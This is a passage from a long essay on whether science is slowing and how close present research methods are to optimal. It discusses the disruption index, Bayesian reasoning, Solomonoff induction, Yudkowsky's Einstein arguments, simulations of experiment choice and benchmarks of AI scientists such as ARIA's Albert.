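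*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst's team submitted the critique. By then it had a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where Holst works, said that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline, but added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, said that the decline remains large. The two sides also disagree about whether Holst's team properly reconstructed the original data, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

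Both sides may be largely right about the numbers. The original averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so a fall of 0.082 is roughly a fifth as large. The comparison is rough because the statistical model also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite. A fall that small would be easy to miss on a chart scaled to show the larger one, but with more than 20 million papers it is far too large to be due to chance.

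Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 higher than average ones on an index that runs from −1 to 1, so the comparison with them is less impressive than it sounds. Either the remaining decline is enormous, or the index is a poor measure of great science. Kohn and Sham's score suggests the second possibility deserves some weight.

### Does the index measure disruption?

Even with perfect records, the index could fall because scientists cite more than they used to. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 5% chance of also citing any particular one of its references. If the paper has 10 references, about 60% of the people who cite it will cite none of them. If it has 40, only about 13% will. If we ignore papers that cite only the older work, the score drops from about 0.2 to −0.74, though the paper is no less original.

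Alexander Petersen and colleagues made this argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). The Economist reports that their later reanalysis suggested disruption may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues object that the steepest decline came decades earlier. They had also adjusted for longer reference lists in their original study and still found a decline.

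Scientists also cite papers for many reasons, including politeness. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that the disruption index treats each citation as evidence of an intellectual debt, so citations made for other reasons add noise. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index cannot detect the paradigm shifts Kuhn described. A paper gets a positive score whenever more later papers cite it alone than cite it with its references, which can easily happen with modest, ordinary research.

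The best reply is that other measures also show a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiled 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of the studies did not use citations. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compared the features of cars and mobile phones, and one used images of Japanese woodblock prints.

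This is weaker evidence than 105 independent confirmations would be. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write the inventory, many of the studies use the same few databases, and Wu and colleagues started from work that cited four well-known papers on disruption, though they added manual searches. The woodblock prints also suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that the first items in any collection have few earlier ones to resemble, while later items have more. A measure based on resemblance may therefore fall as almost any tradition grows, whether or not its members have become less inventive.

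The evidence for falling output per researcher is stronger than the evidence for falling originality. Bloom and colleagues' result does not depend on papers' reference lists, and it is hard to dispute that chip makers needed far more people to keep up the same rate of improvement.

### Why research might be slowing

People have offered three main explanations for a slowdown, with very different implications for the near-optimality claim. One is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. On the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*, James Evans, who studies how science works, compared this to Wikipedia. In its first year, anyone could start the article on Africa, but today it is hard to find a subject that lacks a page. A much better inquirer would also run out of easy subjects, so this explanation suggests a limit that any intelligence would meet.

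In their original study, Park and colleagues doubted that the index fell because easy discoveries were running out. The index fell in every field they studied, and different fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. That objection is much weaker if missing references caused a good part of the similarity between the fields' declines.

Even if the easy discoveries have been used up, that would be only modest evidence that present methods are near-optimal. How easy a discovery is depends on the tools available. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek found bacteria in the scrapings from his teeth, which was easy with his lenses and impossible without them. Growing difficulty also doesn't show how good present methods are. If every discovery becomes ten times harder whatever the method, a method twice as good as ours will still produce discoveries twice as fast.

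Another explanation is that each researcher has to learn more before contributing. This would be a limit on people rather than on inquiry. A mind that could read faster, or copy what another mind had learned, would largely avoid it, and better textbooks and search tools would help people too. This explanation counts against the claim that no intelligence could do much better, though Deutsch could reply that it concerns only speed and memory, which he thinks people can extend.

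Longer training alone cannot explain the 18-fold fall in productivity in semiconductors. Someone who starts original work at 25 and retires at 65 works for 40 years, and starting at 35 cuts that by only a quarter. The burden could do more damage by forcing people to specialise so narrowly that a problem one person could once have solved now needs a large team. The evidence on this is mixed. Park and colleagues found that as the stock of knowledge in a field grew, patents became less disruptive but papers became slightly more so.

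The remaining explanation is that institutions and crowded fields hold back new ideas. Evans and his colleagues analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers. Evans says that as a field publishes more, fewer new ideas become common knowledge within it. Readers cannot keep up, so they fall back on the same famous papers. Scientists also do better in their careers by staying close to what others are doing, which leaves much of the field unexplored.

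His group tried to predict which existing medicines researchers would link to COVID, and the predictions improved by 400% when the model included where scientists were already working. He had expected newcomers to bring new approaches, but most followed the few that others had started in the first weeks of the pandemic. If the properties of the drugs alone had determined what people found, knowing where scientists were working should have improved the predictions much less, even if scientists gathered where the promising drugs were.

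If crowding is a large part of the problem, the near-optimality claim is doubtful, at least for method in the broad sense that includes institutions. Funders could address crowding without cleverer minds or a new law of nature, by spreading researchers out or by backing projects that reviewers disagree about, as Nielsen and Qiu suggest.

Crowding could also account for part of Bloom and colleagues' result. Suppose researchers duplicate one another's work so much that 18 times as many people produce only about four times as many different ideas. Ideas would then have become about four times harder to turn into progress, and duplication would explain the rest of the 18-fold fall. Nobody knows whether four is the right number, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to nature and how much to the way research is organised.

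Comparing fields could help to separate the explanations. Wu and colleagues list some fields in which disruption has risen, including fetal surgery and, after 2014, AI research. These cases fit the first two explanations well, because young or fast-changing fields have more easy discoveries left and less to learn. AI research was also becoming extremely crowded after 2014, which suggests that crowding does not always stop new ideas when there are plenty of easy ones to find. A better test would vary only the crowding. For example, funders could support some groups to work on the same problem without following one another's results, then compare their findings with those of an equal number of people working as usual.

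## What theory says about the best possible method

Comparing two human methods can show which is better, but not how close either is to the best possible method. Mathematicians have also tried defining an ideal way of learning from evidence and then asking how far people fall short of it. The definition starts from a rule that the English clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in the eighteenth century.

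### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If we test 1,000 people, we should expect one true positive and about 50 false ones. So someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2%, of having the disease.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

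The odds of illness before the test were 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one (100% versus 5%), so the new odds are 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. A second positive result, if the second test's errors were independent of the first's, would multiply the odds by 20 again and bring the chance of illness to about 29%.

One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely hypotheses, which roughly doubles the odds on each one that remains. A result that multiplies the odds by 20 provides about 4.3 bits.

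Before running an experiment, a researcher can calculate its expected information gain by averaging the number of bits each possible result would give her, weighted by that result's probability. For a perfectly reliable yes-or-no test, the expected gain is highest, at one bit, when both answers are equally likely. It falls to 0.47 bits if she is already 90% sure of the answer, and to zero if she is certain.

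### Twenty tests or half a million

A researcher has 1,048,576 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If she can test without error which half of the remaining candidates contains the true one, her first test leaves 524,288 candidates, her second leaves 262,144, and her 20th leaves only the true hypothesis. A second researcher who checks the hypotheses one at a time will need about 524,000 tests on average, because each check is expected to yield very little information, only about 0.00002 bits at first. Both have perfect tests and reason without error, but the first needs about 26,000 times fewer tests because she chooses more informative questions.

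Errors slow the halving search only moderately. If each test is right only 90% of the time, the possibility of error removes about 0.47 bits of information from each answer, so a halving test gives the researcher about 0.53 bits instead of one. She needs about 38 tests instead of 20, plus a few more if she wants to be very sure. Errors cause much more trouble for the person who checks hypotheses one at a time. If he tests every hypothesis once, about 105,000 false ones will pass along with the true one, and a hypothesis has to pass seven times in a row before it is more likely true than false.

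Scientists can rarely use halving tests, which each rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A chemist looking for a cure among a million compounds, for example, can't give half a million of them to one mouse. Blood screening is an exception. If one of 1,024 samples is infected, a laboratory can mix a little blood from half of them, test the mixture to learn which half contains the infected sample, and repeat the process with that half, finding the sample in ten rounds. This works because mixing the samples doesn't hide the infection.

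Choosing a test that will rule out half the remaining hypotheses requires knowing what each one predicts. For a million theories of how cells age, working out those predictions could take longer than running the experiment.

Scientists seldom have a complete list of hypotheses, either, so an experiment that seems to rule out half of them may lead people to propose more. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, but found no sign of this motion. Nielsen explains in StationLM's *Michael Nielsen* (2026), a transcript of an interview with Patel, that this result ruled out some theories of the ether, but leading physicists responded by developing others. Michelson still believed in the ether near the end of his life.

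Tests also differ in how long they take and how much they cost. Twenty tests that each rule out half the remaining hypotheses would take two centuries if each took ten years, while a thousand weaker tests that took an afternoon each would be finished within three years. A sensible researcher would compare experiments by the bits of information they yield per year or per dollar.

The factor of 26,000 therefore comes from an artificial case and is not an estimate of how much time laboratories waste. But the calculation identifies a kind of waste that a better method could reduce, namely experiments whose results everyone expects. These have a low expected gain, however carefully researchers randomise and blind them.

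### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Bayes' rule needs a list of hypotheses and their starting odds. In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to supply both. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that might have produced the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The ideal learner discards every program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

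Suppose the data are the digits 01 repeated 500 times. A program that prints 01 forever is short. A program that lists all 1,000 digits and then switches to zeros is much longer, so the learner gives it very little weight and predicts that the pattern will continue. This weighting is a precise version of the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

The scheme limits how many mistakes the learner can make, even if the data continue forever. Whenever the weighted vote is wrong, the learner discards programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, but it never discards the program that is producing the data. If that program is 1,000 bits long, it starts with a weight of one half multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below that program's weight, so it can halve at most 1,000 times, and the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes.

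Nobody can build such a learner. It would have to determine which programs reproduce the data, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop. A real machine could stop each program after a time limit and keep raising the limit, but its users could never tell how close it was to the ideal answer. Even listing the programs is impractical, since there are more possible programs of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe.

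The weights also depend on the programming language, because a law that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters with plenty of data, but with very little data the choice of language can determine which theory ranks highest.

Engineers can usefully compare an engine with its theoretical efficiency limit because real engines reach a good fraction of it. Solomonoff induction doesn't allow such a comparison, because every physical mind falls short of it and nobody knows how much of the human shortfall a better physical mind could make up. Someone who thinks present methods are near-optimal can accept everything Solomonoff proved, since they are comparing those methods only with what intelligences that could exist might achieve. His theory also doesn't answer the objection that improvements shrink as a method approaches the best one, because nobody can calculate where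 the attainable limit is.

### How well people reason without help

Psychologists have measured some human shortfalls directly. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues put the question about the disease test to 60 students and staff at Harvard's medical school and hospitals. Only 11 gave the right answer, which was 2%, and the most common answer was 95%.

In 1960 Peter Wason published an experiment on how people choose tests. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the rule was "numbers that go up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and announced their guess. The rule was "numbers in increasing order", and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. Students who tried 8, 10, 12 learned little because they already expected it to fit. Trying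 1, 2, 17, which their guess ruled out, would have been much more informative.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that this habit of trying cases one expects to fit is often a good strategy when the thing one is looking for is rare. A doctor who suspects that a mushroom is poisonous learns more from people who ate it than from people who didn't. The strategy failed in Wason's task because his rule was unusually broad.

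In *Scientific Method as Cultural Innovation*, the philosopher Robert McCauley (2013) reviews the research and concludes that even scientists are not especially impressive scientific thinkers when they work alone. Some basic abilities come naturally. Babies of six months can detect statistical patterns, and children of three or four can infer causes from how often things happen together. But science also requires people to collect evidence systematically, create conditions that do not occur naturally, and keep criticising one another's theories. McCauley regards this organised criticism as a cultural achievement. Even on a generous count, he finds sustained science in only a small fraction of human societies.

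The weakness of individuals is compatible with the near-optimality claim, because Narayanan and Kapoor credit tools and training, not biology. It also shows how much a method can add. In 1996, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby changed only the way the disease question was written, restating it as a count of people, as in the example above. About three quarters of their subjects got it right, though they were no smarter than the Harvard group.

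### Yudkowsky's argument against waiting for proof

If organised criticism makes up for the weaknesses of individuals, much depends on how efficiently groups weigh evidence. Yudkowsky thinks they do this very badly. In his essay *Faster Than Science*, collected on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that scientists often change their minds for bad reasons, such as following their colleagues, and that each change takes extra evidence to reverse. He adds that some scientists with academic power keep demanding more evidence long after it is clear who is right.

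Yudkowsky's more original argument concerns where hypotheses come from. About four billion equations can be written in 32 bits. Raising one of them from its starting probability to 10% takes about 29 bits of evidence, while raising it from 10% to 90% takes only about six more. Official scientific procedure covers only the second step, since it doesn't matter where a hypothesis came from as long as it passes its tests. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who singles out the right equation must already have had most of the necessary evidence, and so can, for a while, rationally know something that science has not confirmed.

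His main example is Einstein, who was asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, his theory of gravity. According to Read the Sequences' *Einstein’s Speed*, he replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct."

Yudkowsky describes the reasoning behind this confidence. Einstein thought a person in a closed room should have no way of telling how fast the room is moving, and this led him to special relativity. He then wanted to extend the idea to acceleration. Physicists knew that gravity pulls on an object in exact proportion to how hard the object is to push, and Einstein suspected this was no coincidence. If matter curves space and time, a planet could be following the straightest available path. He spent years learning the mathematics of curved spaces and then wrote down the simplest theory with the properties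 he wanted. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein had learned from the known laws of physics what such laws are generally like, and used this to predict a new one.

Yudkowsky imagines an Earth on which less efficient physicists keep adding corrections to Newton's theory for decades. They finally discover relativity after measuring time with clocks on aeroplanes, and they insist that nobody could have found it with less data.

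The argument has a gap, because a right answer can also come from luck. Suppose the evidence narrows the field to 1,000 equally good theories, and 1,000 physicists each defend a different one. One of them will be right, but he had no reason to be more than 0.1% sure. Yudkowsky grants that history mostly remembers the people who guessed right first, but replies that Einstein was right several times in a row, which luck alone would hardly explain. That is a good reply, though Einstein's two theories of relativity grew from the same idea, so the second success is weaker evidence against luck than an independent one would be.

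Institutions also have good reason to demand more evidence than individuals do. Outsiders cannot easily tell an Einstein from a theorist who is equally confident but wrong. If 100 theorists are all certain and only one is right, a journal that accepts papers because their authors are confident will publish 99 mistakes.

Physicists also did not always wait for proof. Nielsen describes experiments from around 1940 on muons, short-lived particles that form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere. Far more muons reached the ground than physicists would have expected without relativity, because time runs slowly for a fast-moving particle. This result was a serious problem for the older view that moving through the ether merely distorts clocks, but most physicists had sided with Einstein decades earlier.

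### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein had much more data in 1905 than the story of the closed room suggests. Maxwell's equations summarised decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism, and physicists had measured the speed of light in moving water. Einstein later said he was not sure whether he had known of the Michelson–Morley experiment. Nielsen thinks he probably had, but that the experiment was not decisive for him.

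Other physicists had the same data but got less far. Hendrik Lorentz had already worked out the central equations of special relativity, but he treated the altered time in them as a mathematical convenience. Henri Poincaré understood that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, but in 1909 he still thought that moving objects shrink because something pushes their particles together. Nielsen suspects that Poincaré knew too much to give up the old view. This case is the best support for Yudkowsky's claim, because better reasoning made the difference rather than more evidence. But the time saved may have been short, since Einstein wrote in 1955 that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

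Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea about gravity in 1907 to general relativity, and he made several serious mistakes along the way. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about half as much as his final theory predicts. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to test this during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained him. If the weather had been good and Freundlich had made accurate measurements, they would have contradicted Einstein's prediction.

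In 1912 Einstein wrote down equations very close to those of general relativity, then rejected them because he wrongly thought they conflicted with Newton's law where gravity is weak. The following year he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a different theory, and Einstein found an argument that seemed to rule out the kind of theory he had originally wanted. He and his friend Michele Besso also used the new theory to calculate Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory can explain, and the new theory accounted for only 18 of them.

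Einstein kept this theory for another two years. When he abandoned it in the autumn of 1915, he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the wrong figure for Mercury was one of his reasons. His revised equations gave the right figure that November, and he completed the new theory a week later.

Yudkowsky writes that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to check a theory he had reached by other means, and that Einstein made no mistakes that needed further experimental evidence to correct. The first claim is wrong, but the second is partly defensible because Einstein needed no new observation. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1859.

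Pure reasoning also left at least one serious rival to Einstein's theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and was simpler than Einstein's. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory could also be written as a theory of curved space and time. But it predicted that the Sun would not bend light and that Mercury's orbit would shift slightly in the wrong direction. Reasoning had reduced an enormous number of possible theories to very few, but physicists needed observations to choose between them.

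Many people have reasoned just as boldly and been wrong. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was perhaps 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young. Yudkowsky himself warns readers not to forget the cases where armchair reasoning failed, and advises them to rely on it only when experiments are too costly or dangerous.

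Einstein's later career is the most telling case. In 1917 he added a term to his equations so that the universe would stay the same size, but the universe turned out to be expanding. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a mistake because astronomers later found evidence for a similar term, though Einstein had added his for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky also thinks Einstein was right to tell Niels Bohr that God does not play dice, but that depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists still dispute. Einstein had a decade of extraordinary success with this approach and finished general relativity at 36. But from the 1920s until he died in 1955, he used much the same kind of reasoning to look for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and he never found one.

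### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks that even Einstein used only a small part of the evidence he had. A summary of his story *That Alien Message*, which readers discussed in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, describes Einstein as more efficient than other physicists but "extremely inefficient in an absolute sense". The story, available on Read the Sequences, is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. When the stars begin to change in brightness, people set to work on what turns out to be a message.

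In the story's best-known claim, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule and watching the world through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He says it would be directly considering the theory, though perhaps not favouring it over Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

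A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that this is wrong or at least misleading. He grants that such a mind could learn a great deal from a few pictures. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near its centre move more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could suggest acceleration. But each further frame adds less. If the first 20 frames show constant acceleration, the next will show almost nothing new.

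His main objection is that the pictures do not contain the evidence for Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

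The superintelligence would also have simpler explanations to choose from. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at Newton's theory, it would have to suppose that an enormous mass lies out of view.

The blogger also tricked his readers by using computer graphics for the apple and the grass in his illustrations. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that deduced general relativity from those images would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

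Defenders of the claim reply that the blogger is attacking a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. The blogger takes the passage to mean that the machine would give general relativity a fairly high probability, while Yudkowsky says only that it would be considering the theory. They also argue that people find Newton's theory simpler mostly because they learn it first. Einstein's equations are short to a mind that knows the mathematics of curved spaces well. A photograph holds millions of bits, while the basic laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. Shadows, reflections and drops of water on the apple contain information about light, and the theory of light led Einstein to relativity.

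The reply about light is weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary camera records only three broad bands of colour. A mind that knew nothing else would also have to infer that a camera, a planet and an apple exist, and describing those could take far more bits than describing the laws.

Bayes' rule helps settle part of the dispute. When two theories predict an observation equally well, the observation leaves the odds between them unchanged. Three frames of ordinary video cover about a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released at the first frame falls about two centimetres. Over that distance, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect the difference, so the video would not change the odds between the two theories. General relativity could rank highly only if the machine already rated it as simple, and with so little data,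 that rating depends on the language in which the machine measures simplicity.

Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what "considering" means. On the weakest reading, it is true whatever the frames show, because Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every computable theory before it sees the first one. If "considering" means ranking general relativity among the few best explanations, the objections seem strong. A fairer test of reasoning would give a machine everything physicists knew before Einstein, and some researchers have begun testing whether machines can rediscover relativity this way. The blogger accepts that an AI could have deduced the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, and denies only that it could have done so without those experiments.

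### Choosing experiments at random

Since a mind needs suitable observations, it matters how researchers choose them. Philosophers have recommended strategies such as trying to refute one's own theory or looking for an experiment that separates two rival theories. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used a simulation to compare these strategies in their 2022 preprint *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. The journal *Collective Intelligence* published a version in February 2026.

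The simulated world is a large collection of objects with either 20 or 100 measurable properties. An object might be an alien, with properties such as height, weight and memory. The objects fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters, and within a cluster some properties tend to go together.

Five or ten simulated scientists explore this world. In each experiment, a scientist sets the value of one property, and the program returns an object with that value, with common objects returned more often. The scientist then records all of the object's properties, or half of them in some versions. Her theory is a small neural network that compresses these measurements into three or six numbers and then reconstructs the originals. A good theory reconstructs objects accurately. The scientists also share data or theories, and each simulation ends when the group has made 300 observations.

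The simulated scientists chose experiments in seven ways. Those who sought confirmation usually looked close to an earlier observation that their theory explained well, while those who sought falsification usually looked close to one that it explained badly. Others looked where their theory and a colleague's disagreed, and two groups combined disagreement with confirmation or falsification. Novelty seekers looked as far as possible from everything they had seen. The last group made all its observations at random, and the other six made their first ten and about a tenth of their later ones that way.

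Dubova and colleagues ran 9,060 simulations and scored each theory both on the data the simulated scientists had collected and on 10,000 new objects from the whole simulated world.

| How the scientists chose experiments | Error on their own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
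| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

*Average difference from random choice in the model of Dubova and colleagues. Higher numbers mean worse theories.*

Random choice produced the most accurate theories of the whole world, and confirmation produced the least accurate. But the theories produced by confirmation fit the scientists' own data best, so the scientists with the worst theories had the most reason to feel successful. Marina Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress" in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

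Scientists who followed their theories kept returning to similar objects, so their data became narrower and therefore easier to explain. Scientists who sought novelty collected a wide variety of objects, but too many of them were unusual. Those who chose at random got a sample that was both varied and fairly typical.

Dubova and colleagues had expected falsification and disagreement to do well, so they looked for conditions that would favour theory-driven choice. Starting each scientist with up to 100 random observations did not change the ranking. They also thought novelty might do best when data were very scarce, but it was no better than random choice at first and clearly worse by the time a group had made about 60 observations.

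Careful choice made such a difference in the search among a million hypotheses because not every available test was a halving test. If every test had been, random choice would have worked well too. A researcher who tests a random half of the original list each time, without keeping track of what she has ruled out, needs about 21 tests on average instead of 20. If she can only check hypotheses one at a time, random choice is no better than working down the list. The simulated world resembles the first case, since each experiment returns many measurements and the scientists learn something from nearly every object. Testing random chemicals on a disease is closer to the second case, because most chemicals cure nothing.

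The grading also favours random choice because the new objects appear in proportion to how common they are, so a representative sample resembles the test. Real scientists often care more about a rare case that reveals something new. *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation*, a commentary on a related proposal, argues that explaining all variation is not always the best strategy for efficient science. But it partly agrees with the model, since it holds that good theories are useful because they apply to common situations.

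Researchers can't choose at random without first deciding what to choose from. Jessica Hullman (2022), in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that this decision already requires some theory of what matters. As a compromise, she suggests that researchers define the range of situations their theory is about and sample from it more fairly. For instance, psychologists studying overconfidence used to ask trick questions such as whether Rome or New York is further south. New York is, even though Rome is warmer. People do badly on such questions, so they look overconfident. Drawing pairs at random from all the world's large cities would be a fairer test.

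A reader of Hullman's post described a real dispute that resembles the simulation. Economists disagreed about whether people in experimental games behave as the standard theory predicts. Each side kept confirming its view by choosing games in which the results supported it. Eventually some researchers proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

The most serious objection is that the simulated world contains no hidden mechanisms. Its objects have correlated properties, but no underlying law produces the correlations, and the best possible theory is only an efficient summary of the measurements. In physics, by contrast, Newton's law of gravity explains the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the tides, so someone who discovered it by studying one of these could predict the others. A narrow set of experiments in the simulation can never reveal a law that extends to other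 phenomena in this way. The simulated strategy labeled "falsification" is also much cruder than what philosophers mean by the word. A simulated scientist makes new observations near one that she explained badly, but she never derives a surprising prediction from her theory and tests it.

Galileo studied motion by rolling polished balls down smooth ramps, an unrepresentative sample of moving things. In a random sample, which would have included leaves, carts and birds, friction and air resistance would have hidden the law he was looking for. The case for random choice is therefore stronger in subjects such as the psychology of judgement, where researchers have few general laws to isolate and often want to know how widely a pattern holds. Even there, Dubova says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

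## Machines given scientific problems

A machine might do science faster than people by following their methods, or it might find a better method. Suppose a program plans the same randomised trial that a good statistician would have planned, but takes a minute instead of a month. That is useful, but doctors learn no more from the trial than from the statistician's. The near-optimality claim is about methods, so results like this don't count against it, however many there are. The claim would be in doubt if a machine learned more than trained people can from the same experiments, or found good ideas that experts had missed after decades of looking.

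A difference in method can be hard to tell from a difference in speed, because a fast machine can use methods that would take people too long. A computer might design a telescope overnight by working through a million arrangements of mirrors, which no engineer would do by hand. Deutsch would call this a difference in speed, and he could add that an engineer with a computer has the method too. A fair comparison therefore has to be with what people could have achieved given the same tools and time, which few experiments have measured.

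### Rediscovering relativity from old books

In May 2026 five researchers proposed the Einstein test, which gives a machine only the knowledge people had before a great discovery. A committee of experts picks the discovery, collects everything scientists knew before it and removes any later knowledge. The machine trains on this collection, then tries to solve the problem scientists faced at the time. It can request experiments, and a team of experts supplies any results that scientists could have obtained then. The test ends when the machine reports success, gives a wrong answer or stops trying.

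Posing the problem fairly is difficult. One suggestion for testing a machine on special relativity is to ask it to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured this effect in 1905, so the question would give away much of the answer. The proposal itself warns against such hints.

A machine that passed the test would have matched one of the best scientists in history, but it would not necessarily have a better method. Researchers could look for a better method by making the test harder, removing knowledge a year at a time. If a machine still reached special relativity with only the physics known in 1890, it would have needed less evidence than Einstein, Lorentz or Poincaré did.

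Michael Hla tried something similar on a small scale. He trained a language model on text from before 1900, then described to it the results of experiments that led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. By his account, the model was too small to reason properly, but it occasionally produced the right idea. It suggested, for example, that light comes in definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region.

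These answers are intriguing but weak evidence. A model that produces many answers will produce some good ones by luck, and a reader who knows modern physics will notice them. Hla also knew which experiments mattered when he chose what to describe. If Yudkowsky is right that most of the work is singling out a hypothesis worth testing, Hla had already done part of that work for the model by choosing those experiments.

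The small size is hard to avoid, because language models improve with more text and people have written far more since 1900 than before. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, which a team led by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained on English texts published before 1931. The later cutoff provides more text but rules out relativity as a test, since physicists had been writing about it for 25 years by then. Later knowledge can also leak into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book.

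In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead use modern models and rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model cannot simply repeat what it has read about them. This allows researchers to test the strongest models available, but a model that has read thousands of accounts of a discovery may still recognise it in the puzzle.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

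Inventing the laws is a more reliable way to keep the answers out of the training data. ARIA, a British research funding agency, did this for a system called Albert. According to ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built Albert to find out whether language models can discover rules they have never seen. They placed it in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules and behaves unlike anything on Earth.

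ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) explains how Albert divides the work among several agents, which are language models with different instructions. The Explorer makes initial observations with simulated instruments. The Theorist proposes hypotheses, some riskier than others, and designs an experiment for each. The Director picks a hypothesis to test, and the Technician runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the Director judges the theory complete or 24 hours pass. This process closely resembles the schoolbook sequence, so the study tests whether a machine can carry out a human method.

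The results varied a lot between worlds. Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some of those rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably among models released in the six months before the report.

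ARIA scored the models generously. It ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with a 40% chance of finding each of five rules would find two per run on average, but its best of three runs would average about 2.9. ARIA also subtracted nothing for wrong rules, so a theory with five true rules and ten false ones would have received full marks, even though a scientist who had only that theory could not tell which rules were true.

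ARIA reported no scores for human scientists in these worlds, so the results don't show whether Albert chose its experiments better or worse than a person would have. A second benchmark is slightly more informative about methods. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material, and it lost points for every experiment. Some versions could write programs, including ones to search for good mixtures, and some could keep notes on strategy from earlier runs. In 50 runs of each version, these abilities helped surprisingly little. The programs were sometimes useful, but at other times Albert spent most of a run debugging them.

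### Can a language model invent an axiom?

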